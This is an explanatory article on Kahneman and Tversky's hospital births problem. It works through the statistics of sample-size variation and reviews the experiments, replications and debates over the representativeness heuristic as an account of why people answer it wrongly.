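# The hospital births problem and insensitivity to sample size

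## What is the hospital births problem, and why is the smaller hospital the right answer?

The hospital births problem is a short probability question that tests whether people understand that small samples vary more than large ones. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published it in 1972. Researchers also call it the maternity ward problem or the Hospital Task, and they have given it to schoolchildren, university students and trainee mathematics teachers. Most people answer it wrongly, and psychologists have disagreed about why.

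The best-known version comes from Tversky and Kahneman's *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974). A town has two hospitals. The larger one delivers about 45 babies a day and the smaller one about 15. Roughly 50% of all babies are boys, but the exact share varies from day to day. For one year, each hospital records the days on which more than 60% of its newborns are boys. Which hospital records more of these days? Respondents choose between the larger hospital, the smaller hospital and "about the same", defined as "within 5 percent of each other".

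The answer is the smaller hospital. On the simplest assumptions, it would average about 55 days a year on which more than 60% of the babies born are boys, compared with about 25 at the larger hospital.

### How much a day's births can vary

The babies born in one hospital on one day are a sample, and the number of babies, 15 or 45, is the sample size. The true share of boys among all births, 50% here, is the population parameter. The share on a single day will rarely be exactly 50%, and it never will be if a hospital delivers exactly 15 or 45 babies, because an odd number cannot be split evenly.

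Suppose someone records the share of boys born in the small hospital every day for many years and plots how often each value occurs. The plot will come close to the sampling distribution, which describes how a result such as the share of boys varies across many samples of the same size. The sampling distributions for the small and large hospitals both center on 50%, but they differ in width. The answer to the problem depends on how much of each distribution lies above 60%.

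The usual measure of width is the standard deviation, roughly the typical distance between a value and the average. For a proportion it is

√(p(1 − p)/n)

where p is the population parameter and n is the sample size. With p at 0.5, the formula gives √(0.25/15), or about 12.9 percentage points, for the small hospital. For the large hospital it gives √(0.25/45), about 7.5 points. The 60% line sits 10 points above the average in both hospitals, but 10 points is only 0.77 standard deviations in the small one and 1.34 in the large one. A day beyond the line is fairly ordinary in the first case and a good deal less so in the second.

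Counting babies gives the same result and may be easier to picture. The small hospital averages 7.5 boys a day, and 60% would be 9, an excess of 1.5. The large hospital averages 22.5, and 60% would be 27, an excess of 4.5, which is three times as large. But chance excesses in the large hospital tend to be only about 1.7 times as large (the square root of three), since the standard deviation of the number of boys is about 3.4 there and 1.9 in the small hospital. Chance excesses grow with the square root of the number of births, while the excess needed to reach 60% grows in proportion to the number of births.

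People have long overlooked this square root. The statistician Howard Wainer (2007), in *The Most Dangerous Equation*, traces the general rule to the French mathematician Abraham de Moivre, who described it in 1730. Under this rule, the standard deviation of a sample average equals the standard deviation of the individual cases divided by √n. Wainer's oldest example of people not knowing the rule is the trial of the pyx, a test of English coinage that began in 1150. The testers weighed coins in batches of, say, 100 and allowed the batch to miss its proper weight by one part in 400, the same fraction they would have allowed a single coin. They assumed that errors grow in proportion to the number of coins, so they gave 100 coins a hundred times the allowance of one. Ten times would have been enough, because heavy and light coins partly cancel out. Someone at the mint could therefore pick out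 the heavy coins, melt them down and keep the difference.

### The exact calculation

The standard deviation shows which hospital should record more days on which over 60 percent of the babies are boys, but not how many such days to expect. That number can be calculated by assuming that births are independent and that each baby has an even chance of being a boy. The number of boys then follows the binomial distribution, in which the probability of exactly k boys among n babies is the number of ways to choose k babies out of n, divided by 2ⁿ.

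Since 60% of 15 is exactly 9, "more than 60%" means at least 10 boys in the small hospital. Fifteen births can occur in 32,768 equally likely sequences of boys and girls, and 4,944 of those contain at least 10 boys. The probability is therefore 0.151, or about 55 days a year. In the large hospital, "more than 60%" means at least 28 boys out of 45. The binomial probabilities for 28 through 45 boys add up to 0.068, or about 25 days a year.

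These are expected numbers, and the counts in a real year would differ somewhat. Still, the large hospital's count would equal or exceed the small one's in fewer than one year in a thousand. The third answer is also wrong under either reading of "within 5 percent". It could mean that the two counts differ by no more than 5%, but 55 and 25 are much further apart than that. It could also mean that they differ by no more than 5% of the days in the year, or about 18 days, but the expected gap is 30.

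The small hospital can also expect more days with over 60% girls, about 55 against 25 in the large hospital, because the calculation treats boys and girls the same. In many kinds of data, small units appear at both extremes because small samples vary more. Wainer shows this with kidney cancer in American counties. The counties with the lowest rates and those with the highest are mostly rural, lie in the Midwest, South and West, and have small populations. They are often next to each other, so clean country living is an unlikely explanation for the low rates. A county of 100 people will be in the lowest group if nobody dies of the disease and among the highest if one person does.

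### Does the answer depend on the details?

The figures depend on them quite a lot. The order of the two hospitals does not.

The detail that most affects the count of days is whether a day with exactly 60% boys is included. Exactly 60% is 9 boys out of 15 births or 27 out of 45, so such days are common, and the small hospital has about as many of them as days above 60%. Tversky and Kahneman's question excludes them. A 1997 wording by the education researchers Fischbein and Schnarch makes this explicit by specifying "greater than 9" boys for the small hospital and more than 27 for the large one. Noll and Sharma (2014) reproduce it in *Qualitative meta-analysis on the Hospital Task*.

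Other versions also count days with exactly 60% boys. Jane Watson (2000), in *Preservice Mathematics Teachers' Understanding of Sampling*, gave trainee teachers a worksheet about days with 60% boys or more. The thresholds drop to 9 boys for the small hospital and 27 for the large one, the probabilities rise to 0.304 and 0.116, and the expected counts become about 111 and 42 days. Two of Watson's trainees worked this out formally. One, who had initially thought the hospitals would record roughly the same number of days, looked up 0.30 for the small hospital in binomial tables and used a bell curve to approximate the large one, getting 0.09. The other came closer for the large hospital, with 0.117, by starting the area under the curve at 26.5 boys instead of 27, a standard correction when a smooth curve is used to approximate whole-number counts.

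The number of births varies from day to day around the averages of 15 and 45. If it varies as independent random arrivals do (a Poisson distribution), the expected number of days a year when more than 60% of the babies are boys rises to about 77 at the small hospital and about 32 at the large one. Both rise because 9 boys out of 15 and 27 out of 45 are exactly 60%, which doesn't count. A day with 15 births therefore needs 10 boys, which has a probability of 0.151. The probability is 0.212 with 14 births, when 9 boys are enough, and 0.227 with 16 births, when 10 are enough.

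The true share of boys is about 51.3%, slightly over half. This shifts both sampling distributions toward the 60% line and adds roughly nine days to each hospital's count of days above it, so the gap between the hospitals does not shrink.

| Assumption | Small hospital, days a year | Large hospital, days a year |
|---|---|---|
| More than 60% boys, exactly 15 and 45 births | 55 | 25 |
| 60% boys or more, exactly 15 and 45 births | 111 | 42 |
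| More than 60% boys, births varying around 15 and 45 | 77 | 32 |
| More than 60% boys, true share 51.3% | 64 | 34 |

Replacing "more than" with "less than" does reverse the correct answer. Most days at both hospitals have less than 60% boys, but the large hospital has more of these days, about 323 a year against 254 at the small one. Noll and Sharma note that the 1972 study also had a version with this wording.

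### Why the law of large numbers is not enough

People often explain the answer with the law of large numbers, the theorem that a sample average converges to the population average as the sample grows without limit. More exactly, for any margin of error above zero, the probability that the sample average misses the population average by at least that margin approaches zero as the sample size goes to infinity.

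Sedlmeier and Gigerenzer (1997), in *Intuitions About Sample Size*, point out that the law of large numbers does not apply to problems like the hospital one. The law describes a limit, and a probability that shrinks to zero in the long run can still rise along the way. A hospital with exactly 15 births every day can expect 55 days a year with more than 60% boys, one with exactly 16 can expect 83, and one with 28 can expect 63. These figures are consistent with the law, which does not imply that the hospital with 28 births must record fewer such days than the one with 15.

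Jacob Bernoulli, whose proof of the first version of the law of large numbers was published in 1713, after his death, did work with finite samples. He chose how certain he wanted to be and calculated how many observations he would need. In his example, the true proportion was 60%, and he wanted the observed proportion to be 1,000 times more likely to fall within two percentage points of that figure than outside that range. He calculated that this would take 25,550 observations. In the hospital problem, by contrast, the sample sizes are given and the probabilities are unknown.

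The smaller hospital is the right answer because the variance of a sample average depends on sample size. Variance is the square of the standard deviation, and the variance of a sample average is the population variance divided by the sample size, n. This holds exactly at every sample size. The large hospital has three times as many births, so the variance of its average is a third of the small hospital's, 0.0056 against 0.0167. Kahneman and Tversky's 1972 paper, as quoted in Bar-Hillel's *The role of sample size in sample evaluation* (1979), describes this principle as the notion that "sampling variance decreases in proportion to sample size".

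A strict reader could still object that variance measures the overall width of a distribution, while the question asks about only one part of it. Sedlmeier and Gigerenzer therefore count the variance formula as a partial justification and discuss two results that go further. One is Chebyshev's inequality, which sets an upper limit on the probability that an average differs from its expected value by a given amount or more. For a difference of 10 percentage points or more in either direction, the limit is 0.56 for the large hospital and 1.67 for the small one, which is uninformative because a probability can never exceed 1. The inequality is of little use here because the true probabilities could lie anywhere below these limits, so it can't show which hospital's is higher.

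The central limit theorem states that the sampling distribution of an average approaches a bell curve as n grows. If boys and girls are equally likely, the fit is already decent at 15 births. When two bell curves have the same center, the wider one has more of its area above any value greater than the center. The smaller hospital has the wider curve, and its area above 60% is 0.219, compared with 0.090 for the larger hospital, or about 80 and 33 days a year. These figures are close to those for hospitals whose number of births varies from day to day, because a smooth curve and a varying number of births both even out the effects of whole-number thresholds.

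The same accidents explain how a hospital with 28 births a day can record more days above the threshold than one with 15. The two distributions are similar enough in width that the position of the threshold can determine which hospital records more. Sedlmeier and Gigerenzer also mention exceptions from the statistician Stephen Stigler, who showed that a smaller sample can give the better estimate for some unusual populations. At 15 births against 45, the difference in width is far too large for any such effect, and the exact binomial calculation confirms this.

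## What did Kahneman and Tversky find, and has it been replicated?

Psychologists in the 1960s thought fairly well of people's statistical intuitions. In 1967, Cameron Peterson and Lee Roy Beach reviewed more than 160 experiments in which people estimated averages, variances and correlations or revised a probability as evidence came in. They concluded that probability theory and statistics could be the basis for psychological models of human inference. Lejarraga and Hertwig (2021), in *How Experimental Methods Shaped Views on Human Competence and Rationality*, trace this outlook to Ward Edwards, whose reviews of 1954 and 1961 founded the field. Edwards thought that people, or at least college students, were fairly good statisticians. Their judgments differed in the right direction, though not always by the right amount.

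If Edwards was right, people should make only a mild error on the hospital problem. They might underestimate how many more days with over 60% boys the small hospital records, but they should still choose the small hospital. Kahneman and Tversky came to doubt that people get even the direction of the difference right, and they tested fellow psychologists first.

### The 1971 questionnaire

At two psychology conferences in 1969, Tversky and Kahneman collected answers to a questionnaire from 84 people, including several who had written statistics texts, according to Kahneman and Frederick (2012). In the best-known question, a researcher has tested 20 subjects and found a statistically significant result that supports a theory, with z = 2.23. (The z value is the size of the effect divided by its standard error, the typical error in measuring it.) The researcher plans to test 10 more subjects.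 Respondents estimated the probability that this second group, taken separately, would also give a significant result.

In *Belief in the law of small numbers*, Tversky and Kahneman (1971) reported a median answer of 0.85. A reasonable answer is about 0.48. Only 9 of the 84 respondents answered between 0.40 and 0.60.

The lower figure follows from the same square-root rule as the answer to the hospital problem. Suppose the first study measured the effect exactly. The expected z value grows with the square root of the number of subjects, so halving the group divides it by √2, from 2.23 to about 1.58. The second result has to reach 1.645, the usual threshold for a test of an effect in one direction. This threshold is slightly above the expected value, and the result is about equally likely to fall above or below that value, so the probability of success is a little under one half, 0.473. A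 second calculation allows for error in the first study and treats all effect sizes as equally plausible beforehand, which gives 0.478. If the theory was already doubtful, the probability is lower.

Other questions showed how this optimism might affect research. One described a doctoral student who had run an experiment on 40 animals and found a single striking result among many variables. Of 75 respondents, 66 recommended repeating the study before publishing, and the median number of animals they recommended for the repeat was 20. With 20 animals, the student would have only slightly more than an even chance of a significant result, even if the effect was exactly as large as it had first appeared.

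Tversky and Kahneman then asked what the student should do if he or she had followed this advice and found a smaller, nonsignificant effect in the same direction. The most common answer, from 30 respondents, was to look for an explanation of the difference between the two groups of animals. Another 26 recommended reporting a tentative finding, and 21 recommended running more animals. Tversky and Kahneman called the search for an explanation indefensible, because chance could easily produce a difference that large. The second effect was about two thirds the size of the first, so the repeat had gone roughly as well as anyone could expect with 20 animals.

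A question about correlations produced a larger error. A study of 100 subjects had found 27 significant correlations, and respondents estimated how many would be significant again in an exact repeat with 40 subjects. Their median estimate was 18. Tversky and Kahneman considered 8 to 10 a generous estimate. They added that a researcher who picked 40 of the original 100 subjects at random and recalculated the correlations would find fewer than 18 significant.

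These answers are good evidence that many research psychologists expected too much of small samples, a mistake Tversky and Kahneman called belief in the law of small numbers. But the psychologist Moin Syed, who assessed Hong and Feldman's plan to repeat the study, described the original as "shockingly sparse" on its method, sample and findings. In *Should we believe in the "belief in the law of small numbers?"* (2023), Syed also wrote that, as far as he knew, nobody had replicated it. Hong and Feldman planned to put reworded questions to people outside the profession.

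Hong and Feldman also intended to vary the sample sizes, which the 1971 questionnaire had kept fixed within each scenario. This matters for the hospital problem because answers to the questionnaire can't show whether someone ignores sample size or notices it and still overrates small samples. A psychologist who gives a probability of 0.85 for a group of 10 is too confident, but might have given 0.95 for a group of 40.

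### Samples of 10, 100 and 1,000

In their 1972 experiments, Kahneman and Tversky asked people to estimate how often a sample's result would fall into each of several ranges. People gave nearly the same distribution for samples of 10, 100 and 1,000.

Respondents estimated a probability of around 15% that between 55% and 65% of the babies would be boys, regardless of sample size. With 10 births, the actual probability is 20.5%, and 6 boys is the only result in this range. With 100 births, it is 13% or 18%, depending on whether a sample with exactly 55 boys counts. With 1,000 births, it is below one in a thousand.

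An estimate of 15% is therefore tolerable for 10 births and about right for 100. For 1,000 it is more than a hundred times too high, because the share of boys is almost always close to 50%. The chance that the share lies between 45% and 55% is 25% with 10 births, 73% with 100 and over 99% with 1,000, so the same set of estimates cannot be right for all three.

People made the same error with averages. Tversky and Kahneman reported in 1974 that respondents gave the same probability of an average height above 6 feet whether the sample contained 10, 100 or 1,000 men. The correct probabilities differ greatly. Suppose men average 5 feet 10 inches, with a standard deviation of 3 inches. About one man in four is then taller than 6 feet, but a random group of 10 will average more than 6 feet a little under 2% of the time, and a group of 100 practically never will.

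Edwards had allowed for judgments that move too little. In these tasks the judgments hardly moved at all.

### The answers to the hospital problem

Someone estimating a distribution for one sample may not think about its size. Sample size is harder to overlook in the hospital problem, which includes two sizes and requires a comparison. Tversky and Kahneman presented it in 1974 as a case in which people missed the role of sample size even though the wording emphasized it.

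Of 95 undergraduates, 53 said that the two hospitals would record about the same number of days with over 60% boys, 21 chose the larger hospital, and 21 chose the smaller, which is the correct answer. So 22% answered correctly, less than the third expected if everyone had guessed at random.

The even split among the 42 students who expected a difference is as informative as the majority's answer. If these students had a weak but sound sense of how size affects variation, most of them should have chosen the smaller hospital, but only half did.

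Tversky and Kahneman concluded that this basic principle of statistics "is evidently not part of people's repertoire of intuitions". The counts support a narrower conclusion, that most of these students did not apply the principle to this question. They might have applied it to another. The sample of 95 students is also modest. By the usual 95% margin of error, the share of correct answers among similar students could be anywhere from about 15% to 31%, though that whole range is below the one third expected from guessing.

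### Which sample is better evidence?

In the problems so far, the population is known and people judge what samples from it will look like. Tversky and Kahneman also described the reverse case, in which the sample is known and the population is in doubt. An urn holds red and white balls, two thirds of one color and one third of the other. One person draws 5 balls and gets 4 red and 1 white. Another draws 20 and gets 12 red and 8 white. Who should be more confident that red is the majority color?

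The second person has the better evidence, but most people feel that the first person's is much stronger, because 80% of the first sample is red, compared with 60% of the second.

A red ball is twice as likely to come from a mostly red urn (probability 2/3) as from a mostly white one (1/3). Each red ball therefore doubles the odds in favor of a red majority. Each white ball halves them, by the same reasoning. If the two possibilities were equally likely at the start, the posterior odds, meaning the odds after the evidence has been taken into account, are

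2^(number of red balls − number of white balls) to 1

For the first draw, the exponent is 4 − 1 = 3, which gives odds of 8 to 1, or a probability of about 89%. For the second, it is 12 − 8 = 4, which gives odds of 16 to 1, or about 94%.

The proportion of red balls alone does not determine the answer. A sample of 100 balls with 60 red has the same proportion as the second draw, but its surplus of 20 red balls gives odds of about a million to one. Someone who judges by proportion alone will find the two samples equally convincing.

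People also gave odds far less extreme than the correct ones in problems of this type. Edwards had called this conservatism, because people seemed to draw too little certainty from evidence. Tversky and Kahneman remarked at the time that the psychologists who answered the 1971 questionnaire did the opposite and drew too much. Ignoring sample size can lead to both errors, because people who ignore it tend to trust small samples too much and large ones too little.

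Edwards's group had used similar problems, with poker chips drawn from bags, and had judged people's statistical intuitions more favorably. In their 1972 paper, Kahneman and Tversky called their results "discouraging" for anyone who saw people as reasonable intuitive statisticians. Lejarraga and Hertwig think a change of method helps explain the contrast. Researchers in Edwards's tradition often had people learn from a series of observations, whereas Kahneman and Tversky described a situation in writing and asked for a judgment. In a sample of 604 experiments, Lejarraga and Hertwig found that written descriptions dominated the research after 1974. If they are right about the effect of method, the older and newer findings conflict less than they seem to.

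### Scientists and online volunteers

No one published a direct replication of the 1972 paper as a whole until 2024, when a team of psychologists reported a preregistered study, meaning that they had fixed their plan before collecting data. They gave nine of the 1972 problems to 623 people recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and replicated eight of the nine results. The original findings were evidently not peculiar to undergraduates of the early 1970s. But the eight results cover several kinds of judgment, so they are better evidence for the paper's general pattern than for any one figure, such as the 22% who solved the hospital problem.

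The pharmacologist Ray Dingledine gave the hospital problem to scientists, expecting them to answer more objectively than undergraduates (*Why Is It so Hard to Do Good Science?*, 2018). He distributed about 70 questionnaires in three basic science departments at Emory University and got 44 back, from faculty members, postdoctoral fellows, graduate students and senior technicians.

| Answer | Undergraduates, as printed in 1974 | Scientists, Dingledine |
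|---|---|---|
| The larger hospital | 21 (22%) | 3 (7%) |
| The smaller hospital | 21 (22%) | 18 (41%) |
| About the same | 53 (56%) | 23 (52%) |

Dingledine described his questionnaire results as essentially the same as the originals. That is fair for the answer "about the same", which about half of each group chose, but the remaining answers look quite different. Among respondents who expected the hospitals to differ, 18 of 21 scientists chose the smaller one, compared with 21 of 42 undergraduates. Scientific training may not have made people much more likely to notice that size matters, but most of the scientists who did notice knew which hospital to choose.

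That comparison rests on very few people, and Dingledine was cautious even about the overall improvement. He compared his 41% with 20% of 97 undergraduates in the original study, which differs slightly from the 21 of 95 printed in 1974. The improvement was statistically significant (p = 0.041), but he calculated that the comparison had a power of only 52%, meaning that a study this small would detect a real difference of this size about half the time. The psychologists in the 1971 study had overlooked the same weakness in the replications they recommended.

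Dingledine also overestimated how often each hospital would record more than 60% boys. His simulation gave about 98 days a year for the small hospital and 48 for the large one, but the exact calculation gives 55 and 25. The small hospital still records about twice as many such days in his simulation, so the error does not change which answer is correct.

A second question used the kidney cancer data that Wainer had discussed. Dingledine told one group of scientists that the American counties with the lowest rates were mostly rural and sparsely populated, and asked what they made of it. Some suggested better diets, less stress or healthier living. A few mentioned the small populations, and one gave the full answer, that smaller samples vary more. Another group read the same description with "highest" in place of "lowest". They proposed poor access to health care, contaminated groundwater and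 unhealthy lifestyles, and none of the answers that Dingledine lists mentions population size. The scientists readily proposed causes for patterns that chance could have produced, like the psychologists who wanted the doctoral student to explain two differing results.

None of this shows how scientists treat their own data. A scientist filling in a 15-minute questionnaire has little reason to calculate anything. According to the science magazine Cosmos, Dingledine concedes that his study does not establish whether the same biases affect how researchers plan and evaluate their own projects.

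Dingledine also asked about birth orders, which Kahneman and Tversky had used in 1972. He listed three sequences of eight births: four boys followed by four girls, eight girls, and an irregular mixture. Each has a probability of 1 in 256, yet 24 of the 44 scientists said that the three were not equally likely. Some may have compared the numbers of boys and girls instead of the exact sequences. Four boys and four girls in any order has a probability of 27%, which is much higher than the probability of eight girls.

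In the original 1972 question, about families with six children, most people judge the birth order boy, girl, boy, boy, boy, boy to be less common than girl, boy, girl, boy, boy, girl, although the two are equally likely if boys and girls are. *Is it a judgment of representativeness?* reports three later experiments, with 1,136 participants in all, that repeated this result and then reversed it. The 1972 question had asked people to compare the uneven order with the more balanced one. When the experimenters swapped the two orders in the question, participants judged the uneven order to be more common. The same reversal appeared in a second experiment, which removed any difference in how representative the orders looked. The researchers concluded that people had taken the direction of the comparison as a hint about which order was more common.

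## Does representativeness explain the error?

Kahneman and Tversky's explanation is that when people are asked how probable a sample result is, they answer an easier question, which is how much the result looks like the population it came from. They called this shortcut the representativeness heuristic. *Subjective probability* (Kahneman and Tversky, 1982), a reprint of the 1972 paper, defines it as judging a sample by how far it is "similar in essential properties to its parent population" and how far it "reflects the salient features of the process by which it is generated".

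The part about the process covers whether a sample looks random. Tversky and Kahneman (1981), in *Judgments Of and By Representativeness*, give the example that 53 men and 47 women may seem more representative of 100 people picked at random than 50 of each, because an even split looks too regular for chance, even though it is more probable.

The argument about sample size needs only the part about the population. In 1974 Tversky and Kahneman set it out roughly like this:

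1. People judge the probability of a sample result by its similarity to the population parameter.
2. That similarity does not depend on the size of the sample. A day with 60% boys is 10 percentage points away from 50%, whether the hospital delivered 15 babies or 45.
3. The probability that people give to the result will therefore not depend on sample size either.

In the hospital problem, the description "more than 60 percent boys" is the same for both hospitals, so such a day is equally representative of the population in each. If people judge probability by representativeness, they will find such a day equally probable in each hospital and answer "about the same". Tversky and Kahneman qualified this explanation with "presumably" because they were inferring people's reasoning from their answers.

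Tversky and Kahneman had more evidence for some other problems. One described Steve, a shy and tidy man, and listed several occupations he might have. People ranked the occupations in exactly the same order whether they were judging probability or similarity to the stereotype. For the hospital problem, Tversky and Kahneman reported only which answer each student chose, with no separate ratings of resemblance. The missing ratings are a gap by the standard they set in 1981, when they wrote that representativeness can explain judgments of probability only if people can assess it meaningfully and without relying on impressions of probability.

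The representativeness heuristic differs from belief in the law of small numbers, though the two are easy to confuse. People who expect even small samples to match the population closely would also answer "about the same", since they would expect very few days above 60% at either hospital. But that belief cannot explain why people expected far too much variation in samples of 1,000 births. Judging by resemblance can produce that mistake, because it leads people to expect the same variation at every sample size.

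### How well does it fit the answers?

If the 95 students had judged only by resemblance, all of them should have said "about the same", but only 53 did. Representativeness also doesn't explain why 21 students chose the larger hospital.

Guessing could account for the students who chose either hospital, but it would then also account for some of those who answered "about the same". Suppose that everyone who did not use the heuristic guessed evenly among the three answers. If guessing produced 21 choices of each hospital, it should also have produced about 21 of the "about the same" answers, which leaves 32 students, a third of the group, for the heuristic to explain. This assumption is crude, and the true number could well be higher, but it cannot exceed the 53 students who answered "about the same".

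Even those 32 may not have compared anything with a population. A student with no idea how the number of births affects the result has no reason to favor either hospital and would naturally choose "about the same". Sedlmeier and Gigerenzer reproduce a later problem about the average height of men registering at two post offices. Its third answer is that there is "no reason to expect" more of the days being counted at one office than at the other. Someone with no opinion could choose that answer, but so could someone confident that the two numbers will be equal, so neither version of the third answer can distinguish ignorance from a judgment of resemblance.

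Sedlmeier and Gigerenzer had a different complaint, that Kahneman and Tversky had "only loosely defined" representativeness in this setting, as the similarity of a sample's proportion or average to the population's. The definition matters because the second step of the argument holds if similarity is measured in percentage points but fails if it is measured in standard deviations. A day with 60% boys is more standard deviations from the expected proportion at the large hospital than at the small one, so someone who judged similarity that way would correctly choose the small hospital.

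In *Representativeness Reconsidered* (1982), the psychologist Maya Bar-Hillel, who had helped with the 1972 research, describes a case in which people seem to use an even cruder measure. In one school program 65% of the students are boys, and in another 45% are. People expected a class with 53% boys to belong to the first program, apparently because boys are the majority in both the class and that program. Yet 53% is closer to 45% than to 65%, in percentage points as well as in standard deviations. If the class is otherwise equally likely to come from either program, the program with 45% boys is the better guess.

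Tversky and Kahneman also described a case in which resemblance does depend on the number of people. In 1981 they wrote that a man of average height, weight, age and income is representative of the American population, but that 100 such men are not, because a group that large should show some variety. So representativeness explains the error only if people compare one percentage with another and ignore the number of births. The near-identical estimates for 10, 100 and 1,000 births suggest that people often do this, and are better evidence for the explanation than the hospital answers are.

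### Bar-Hillel's objections

Bar-Hillel accepted that people judge by resemblance and that this leads to mistakes, but she doubted that it caused every mistake psychologists had blamed on it.

Some errors do follow directly from judging probability by resemblance. People thought the tennis champion Björn Borg was more likely to lose the first set and then win the match than to lose the first set. The first outcome can't be more likely, because it requires him to lose the first set. But a comeback seems more like Borg than a lost set does, so adding the win increases the resemblance while reducing the probability.

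By contrast, people who neglect sample size may judge resemblance quite accurately but err by leaving sample size out. Early studies blamed the heuristic for this omission and for similar neglect of base rates (how common something is to begin with) and the reliability of evidence. Bar-Hillel gave three reasons to doubt the connection.

Bar-Hillel points out that people sometimes ignore factors such as base rates when there is no resemblance to judge. Her example is the suicide problem. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy in Probability Judgments* (1977), she told 37 people that 80% of adults aged 25 to 35 are married and 20% are single, and that the percentage of suicides is three times larger among the single. She then asked how many of 100 suicides in this age group were single. The median answer, and the most common one, was 75.

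The correct answer is 43%. There are 80 married people for every 20 single people, so at three times the rate, single people account for 60 deaths for every 80 among married people, or 60 out of 140. The answer 75% would be right if the two groups were the same size. Bar-Hillel gave 14 variants to about 600 people, and 75% remained the most common answer in all but one. That variant used a ratio of nine to one, and the most common answer was 90%, which also ignores the difference in group size.

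The question contains no personality sketch and no stereotype to compare it with, yet people left out the sizes of the groups, so neglecting a relevant number does not prove that someone is judging by resemblance. This result does not show the same for the hospital problem, because the number neglected here is a base rate, while the one neglected in the hospital problem is a sample size.

Bar-Hillel herself proposed that people rank information by how relevant it seems and let the top-ranked item override the rest. She tested this by changing the story and keeping the numbers. In one problem, 85% of a city's taxis are Blue and 15% are Green, and a witness who is right 80% of the time says that the taxi in an accident was Green. People typically put the chance that it was Green at 80%, ignoring how few Green taxis there are. The correct figure is 41%. In another problem, one of two motors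 has caused 85% of past breakdowns and the other 15%, and a test that is right 80% of the time points to the second motor. The median answer from 39 people was a 40% chance that this motor was at fault. A motor's history of breakdowns seems relevant to whether it caused the latest one, whereas the number of taxis in a city seems to have little to do with one accident.

Four other stories with the same numbers gave medians between 38% and 75%, so apparent relevance made people use the base rate, but not well. Something similar could happen in the hospital problem, where the number of births may seem irrelevant to a question about percentages. But Bar-Hillel never asked people to rate relevance directly, so her account has the same gap as Kahneman and Tversky's.

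Her next reason was that people do sometimes use sample size when resemblance plays no part. In her 1979 experiments, people judged a large sample more likely than a small one to give an accurate estimate of a population average. This is a weaker objection to the heuristic than it may appear, because people who are not judging by resemblance can use whatever they know about samples, and one would expect them to. The finding is a much bigger problem for the view that people know nothing about samples.

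The remaining objection concerns a task in which people plainly were judging by resemblance. They read a sketch of a graduate student, Tom W., and predicted his field of study. The experimenters led one group to expect such predictions to be accurate and another to expect them to be inaccurate. Both groups made essentially the same predictions, but the group expecting low accuracy was less confident in them. People had therefore noticed that the evidence was poor, but had not adjusted their predictions for it.

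### A judgment and the confidence in it

Bar-Hillel proposed that resemblance may determine people's initial judgment of probability, while sample size and reliability affect how confident they are in it. She called the initial judgment a first-order probability and the confidence a second-order probability. Whether people's confidence affects their final answer may depend on whether they can combine the two.

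People who base an estimate on resemblance and then trust a larger sample more are doing informally what statistics textbooks recommend for estimating an unknown proportion. Suppose a researcher wants to estimate the share of boys in a population. Nine boys out of 15 births and 27 out of 45 both give a best estimate of 60%, the same as the share in the sample. The margin of error depends on the number of births, and is about 25 percentage points either way for 15 births and 14 for 45.

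The hospital problem does not allow this. The true share of boys is known and the question is how often samples stray from it, so respondents have to account for the number of births in the probability itself. A respondent who feels less sure about the small hospital cannot express that by choosing among three answers, and may still think that days above 60% are equally common at both. Bayesian statistics expresses all uncertainty in a single probability, so it would not represent this confidence separately.

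The proposal fits the evidence well, though Bar-Hillel offered it only as a hypothesis compatible with her three points. It explains the 21 students who chose the larger hospital no better than the original explanation does. In *Representativeness and fallacies of probability judgment* (1984), she reviewed the evidence and concluded that ignoring sample size is "conceptually distinct" from the heuristic. She did not excuse the errors, which she had called "genuine and worrisome".

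### Not knowing a rule and not applying it

Kahneman and Tversky had already softened their position in their 1981 paper. They called the idea that people judge some probabilities by representativeness alone an "extreme hypothesis" and said that most of the data favored a more moderate one. On the moderate view, representativeness strongly influences such judgments without completely dominating them, and the effect of sample size depends on the problem, the design of the experiment, the respondents' training and any hints they get. This view is easier to defend than the 1972 position, but it predicts less because almost any result on sample size would be compatible with it.

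Kahneman and Tversky (1982) took a more useful step in *On the study of statistical intuitions* by distinguishing two kinds of error. People make an error of application when they know and accept a rule but fail to use it, and an error of comprehension when they do not recognize that the rule is valid.

Their example of an error of application comes from squash, where a game can go to 9 points or to 15. One of the two psychologists asked many squash players, all of whom knew some statistics, which length gives the better player a greater chance of winning. Most said that it made no difference. He then suggested that the better player should prefer the longer game, because an unusual result is less likely in a large sample than in a small one. Nearly everyone agreed at once and admitted the mistake.

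The argument is correct. If the better player wins 55% of the rallies and every rally scores a point, their chance of reaching 9 first is about 66%, and of reaching 15 first about 71%. The players already knew the principle but had not thought of a squash game as a sample of rallies. Most students also said "no difference" about the hospitals, and it is hard to see what the squash players could have been comparing with a population. A defender of the heuristic could reply that a win for the better player seems equally representative of a short game and a long one.

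This was an informal test with no reported counts, and people may agree with an expert out of politeness. But they do not accept every sound argument. Kahneman and Tversky also described Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate concerned with social justice, and asked whether she was more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller active in the feminist movement. The second cannot be more probable, since it is a special case of the first. When given arguments for both answers, 83% of psychology graduate students endorsed the sound one, but only 43% of undergraduates without statistical training did. The squash result therefore may not extend to the undergraduates who answered the hospital problem, who might have been harder to persuade.

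Kahneman and Tversky reported no such test for the hospital problem, but they imagined how Socrates might have taught it. He would get a student to agree that one day's births are a sample, and that large samples deserve more confidence than small ones because they are less likely to be in error. The student would then agree that half boys is the closest thing to the truth, that a day with over 60% boys is a serious departure from it, and that a trustworthy sample should not depart so far. From there, the student could reach the correct answer in one easy step.

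The student may not have known the conclusion from the start. Martin Braine, a psychologist who studied logical reasoning, suggested that a statement is intuitive only if its truth is immediately compelling and a person can defend it in a single step. By that standard, the student may answer every question in the dialogue intuitively and still reach an unintuitive conclusion. Kahneman and Tversky saw no agreed way to distinguish a fair test of intuition from a trick question or from a lesson like this dialogue.

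Hints can also be less obvious. Kahneman and Tversky warned that people tend to treat anything an experimenter varies as relevant, and they cited an experiment in which people used irrelevant base rates because nothing else differed between the problems. The hospital problem contains a similar hint, since one hospital has 45 births and the other has 15. Some students may have concluded that size must matter without knowing in which direction. They would have split about evenly between the hospitals, as the 42 students who expected a difference did. Nobody asked them for their reasons, so this is only a possibility, but it would explain the choices that representativeness cannot.

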